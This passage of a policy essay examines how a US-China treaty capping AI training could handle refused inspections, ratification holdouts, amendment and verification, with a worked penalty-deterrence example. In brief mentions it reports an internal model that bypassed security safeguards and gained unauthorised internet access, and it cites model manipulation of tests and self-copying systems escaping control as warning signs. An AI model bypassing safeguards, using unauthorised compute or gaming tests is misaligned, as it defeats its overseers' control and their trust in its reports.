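In the second event, China or the United States refuses inspections, as Russia did under New START. The table shows how the other country could respond and how soon.

| Time since the refusal | Step | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Call an emergency meeting of the joint commission | The refusing party may stay away |
| A week or two | Refuse inspections and withhold data in return | Neither side can check the other |
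| 30 days | Restore trade restrictions, if the treaty has a snapback clause | The refusing party loses a benefit |
| 3 months | Suspend the cap for material breach, unless the other party objects | Both may train larger systems |
| 6 months | Complete a withdrawal under the treaty's own clause | The departing party is free of the cap |

The Vienna Convention allows a state to shorten the three months in cases of special urgency, but the other side could dispute the urgency too.

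All of these periods are long compared with a training run. By the figures in MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100 chips could in 30 days perform more than 240 times the computation allowed by its proposed cap. The refusing party could therefore finish a system far above the cap before even the fastest sanction took effect. Daley makes the same point about late detection. If inspectors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

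The treaty should therefore attach consequences to the refusal itself, without waiting for proof of a prohibited run. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, a rapid procedure for challenges, and graduated responses such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Monitoring equipment that reports continuously during training would also help, because any gap in its reports would be noticeable within hours.

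A snapback clause would work best if it restored a measure that the injured state controls, which was not the case with the sanctions on Iran. The United States could on its own stop licensing chip sales to China. If the treaty had promised China better chips in return for inspections, refusing an inspection could end the sales automatically. This would penalize China only if it wanted the chips, and Bessent says it has ordered few H200s, the most advanced type it is now allowed to buy. China would need a comparable measure to use if the United States refused an inspection.

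### A needed state refuses to ratify

In the third case, both powers ratify but one of the named states, which hosts many data centres, does not. The treaty therefore stays out of force. No general rule sets a deadline for a treaty to enter into force, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not done so after thirty years.

Several clauses could fill part of the gap. From the day they signed, the signatories would have to avoid acts that defeated the treaty's purpose. If the text allowed provisional application, they could start exchanging declarations and admitting inspectors at once. A waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco would let the two powers apply the cap between themselves. Without a waiver, they would have to bargain with the holdout, as the European Union did with Russia over the Kyoto Protocol, or negotiate a new treaty without the holdout.

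The four-month doubling applies with little correction until the treaty takes effect, because the cap is not yet slowing anyone down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months from signature to entry into force. At the recent rate, task length would grow 32-fold in that time. A cap set above every existing system at signature might be below several systems when it took effect, and the parties would have to decide whether the owners could keep them. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the cap provisionally from signature, but legislatures may object to being bound before they have voted.

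The holdout could also be the United States or China. Trump's opposition to international regulation makes it doubtful that he would submit such a treaty to the Senate. The public is more receptive to slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who want a slower pace may still oppose Chinese inspectors in American data centres. If either power refused to ratify, a waiver or provisional application among the others would leave the most advanced developers unrestrained.

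### Safety research succeeds

Suppose, finally, that an American laboratory finds a method that seems to keep very capable AI systems under human control. The parties would have to respond through the treaty's review and amendment clauses, because the withdrawal clause covers events that have jeopardised a party's supreme interests, and this discovery would hardly do that.

Other scientists would first have to test the method, which could take months or years. China would want its own experts to examine it, but the laboratory might not want to reveal how its models work. If the treaty provided for a yearly review, the parties might then take up to another year to consider the result. They could change the cap only by agreement, so either power could keep it in place indefinitely. An expiry clause would at least end the wait on a set date, whether or not the research had succeeded.

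The parties could shorten the argument by raising the cap in steps. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on 30 November, when they called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and for safeguards before systems cross each threshold. Amodei's outline of US legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. At the recent rate, task length would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 during such a wait. If a step proved dangerous, the parties could refuse to take the next one, but they would still have the systems they had trained. Small steps would therefore be safer, although each would give both governments another chance to disagree.

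### Where AI differs from weapons

Arms control clauses depend on the parties being able to detect a breach. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They did not settle this and other differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators on AI could also leave out whatever they cannot check, but the omission would matter more if developers could switch to the kinds of work the treaty left out.

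Missile silos are easy to identify, while fermenters that make biological weapons are not, according to a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that Daley cites. AI data centres are harder to monitor than silos but easier than fermenters. They need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so a large one is hard to hide, but the same building may serve customers, run intelligence analysis and train a prohibited system. A developer could also split a training run among several companies or countries. A training cap would not cover every improvement, because some models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer.

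Arms control clauses also assume that a party can return to a limit it has broken. A government can destroy a missile while inspectors watch, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model.

Finally, these clauses assume that governments control the activity. Governments own nuclear arsenals, but private companies carry out most advanced AI training in the United States. The US government can still stop them. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article by the international relations researcher Muhammad Amir for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Amir considers this a sign of weakness, because Anthropic said that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability behind the order. The order is stronger evidence that a government can enforce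 a compute cap at home than that it can stop knowledge from spreading, but a cap is not meant to stop that.

Companies may have less control over their AI systems than governments have over companies. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If a system used computing power without its developer's permission, other parties might see a breach that no government had ordered. The negotiators of 1963 discussed a related problem, explosions that nobody could attribute. A treaty could require each party to prevent unauthorised training as well as refrain from it, and the new US-Chinese alert channel would be a natural way to report an accident.

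### Whether verification defeats a pause

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who check how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how fast a country can expand its computing and which sites do military work, so the inspected state restricts what they can see. This leaves doubts about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand stricter inspection, and that increases the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records. A state must also worry about what future systems might infer from the data it hands over now.

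Daley proposes verification equipment that would report whether a state has complied and reveal as little else as possible. The state would have a way to check what it had disclosed. He acknowledges that nobody has shown such equipment can resist a determined government. He also wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to test monitoring methods together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the test ban, but their work took two decades.

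He also suggests a more modest treaty, in which the two powers declare and monitor large training runs without prohibiting them. This would require less of each side and could reduce the fear of surprise. It would suit governments that expect the lead to change hands. If the leading state thinks its advantage could become permanent, it gains little from warning its rival and would gain even less from accepting a cap. Daley therefore considers arms control useful for its inspection methods but a poor guide to what states want, because several nuclear treaties relied on both sides accepting rough equality.

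### Whether rivalry defeats it

Amir thinks that even a conditional pause demands too much trust, because each government would have to give up an advantage now without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He points out that American controls on chip exports did not stop China from making advanced chips, since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing them for Huawei phones within a year. He therefore prefers rules that each state would benefit from following even if others did not, such as human control over lethal decisions and direct communication in a crisis.

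His evidence on chips shows less than he claims. Bessent, who has an interest in defending the controls, says Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. The controls may have delayed China without stopping it, and a pause only requires delay. His preferred rules may also be less self-enforcing than he thinks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A commander who expects to win by deciding faster has a reason to take humans out of the decision.

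ChinaTalk questions whether a country that slows down alone must lose its lead. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This argument applies only to the leader, because if China slowed down alone, American companies would lose nothing they depended on and would pull further ahead. So the United States might be able to slow down without a treaty, while China would have more reason to want one.

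### Shared warning signs and agreed penalties

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority replies that rivals don't need trust or shared values, only agreement on the catastrophes both want to avoid, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves. The parties would choose early signs of these dangers and slow or stop specified kinds of development when the signs appeared. Her examples of signs include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing.

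This reverses the usual relaxation condition, since developers may continue until a sign appears. Governments might accept it more readily than a cap, because they would give up nothing at first. But of these signs, only growth in computing is likely to be visible from outside. The others depend on developers' own tests, and the leading country would have the strongest reason to dispute them. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help, though Wagman acknowledges that this does not settle how one government would know what the other's laboratories were doing.

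She considers perfect verification impossible and wants detection to be likely enough, and penalties heavy enough, that states comply. How large the penalty must be depends on when cheating is detected. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to a government and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If they detect it only after the system is finished, the government keeps the 100, so the penalty must exceed 100 / 0.8 = 125. If they detect it in time to stop it, the government gains only when it escapes detection. Its expected gain is then 20, so any penalty above 20 / 0.8 = 25 is enough. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 200 in the first case and 100 in the second.

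A lasting lead in AI might be worth more than any penalty other states could impose. To address this, Manheim (2026) suggests in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that companies and governments publicly agree that anyone who profits by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligent system that knew of the agreement might then refuse to reward its makers for cheating, or might punish them. That possibility would make cheating less attractive even if no state could enforce the penalty.

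This would deter only a government that expected its own system to hold the broken promise against it. Manheim answers that a system indifferent to such promises would be untrustworthy, so building it would be foolish. But a government planning to cheat would probably want an obedient system and might be confident of getting one. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives slightly. The agreement would also have to distinguish cheating from lawful withdrawal, because an exit clause would be useless to a state that expected to be punished for using it.
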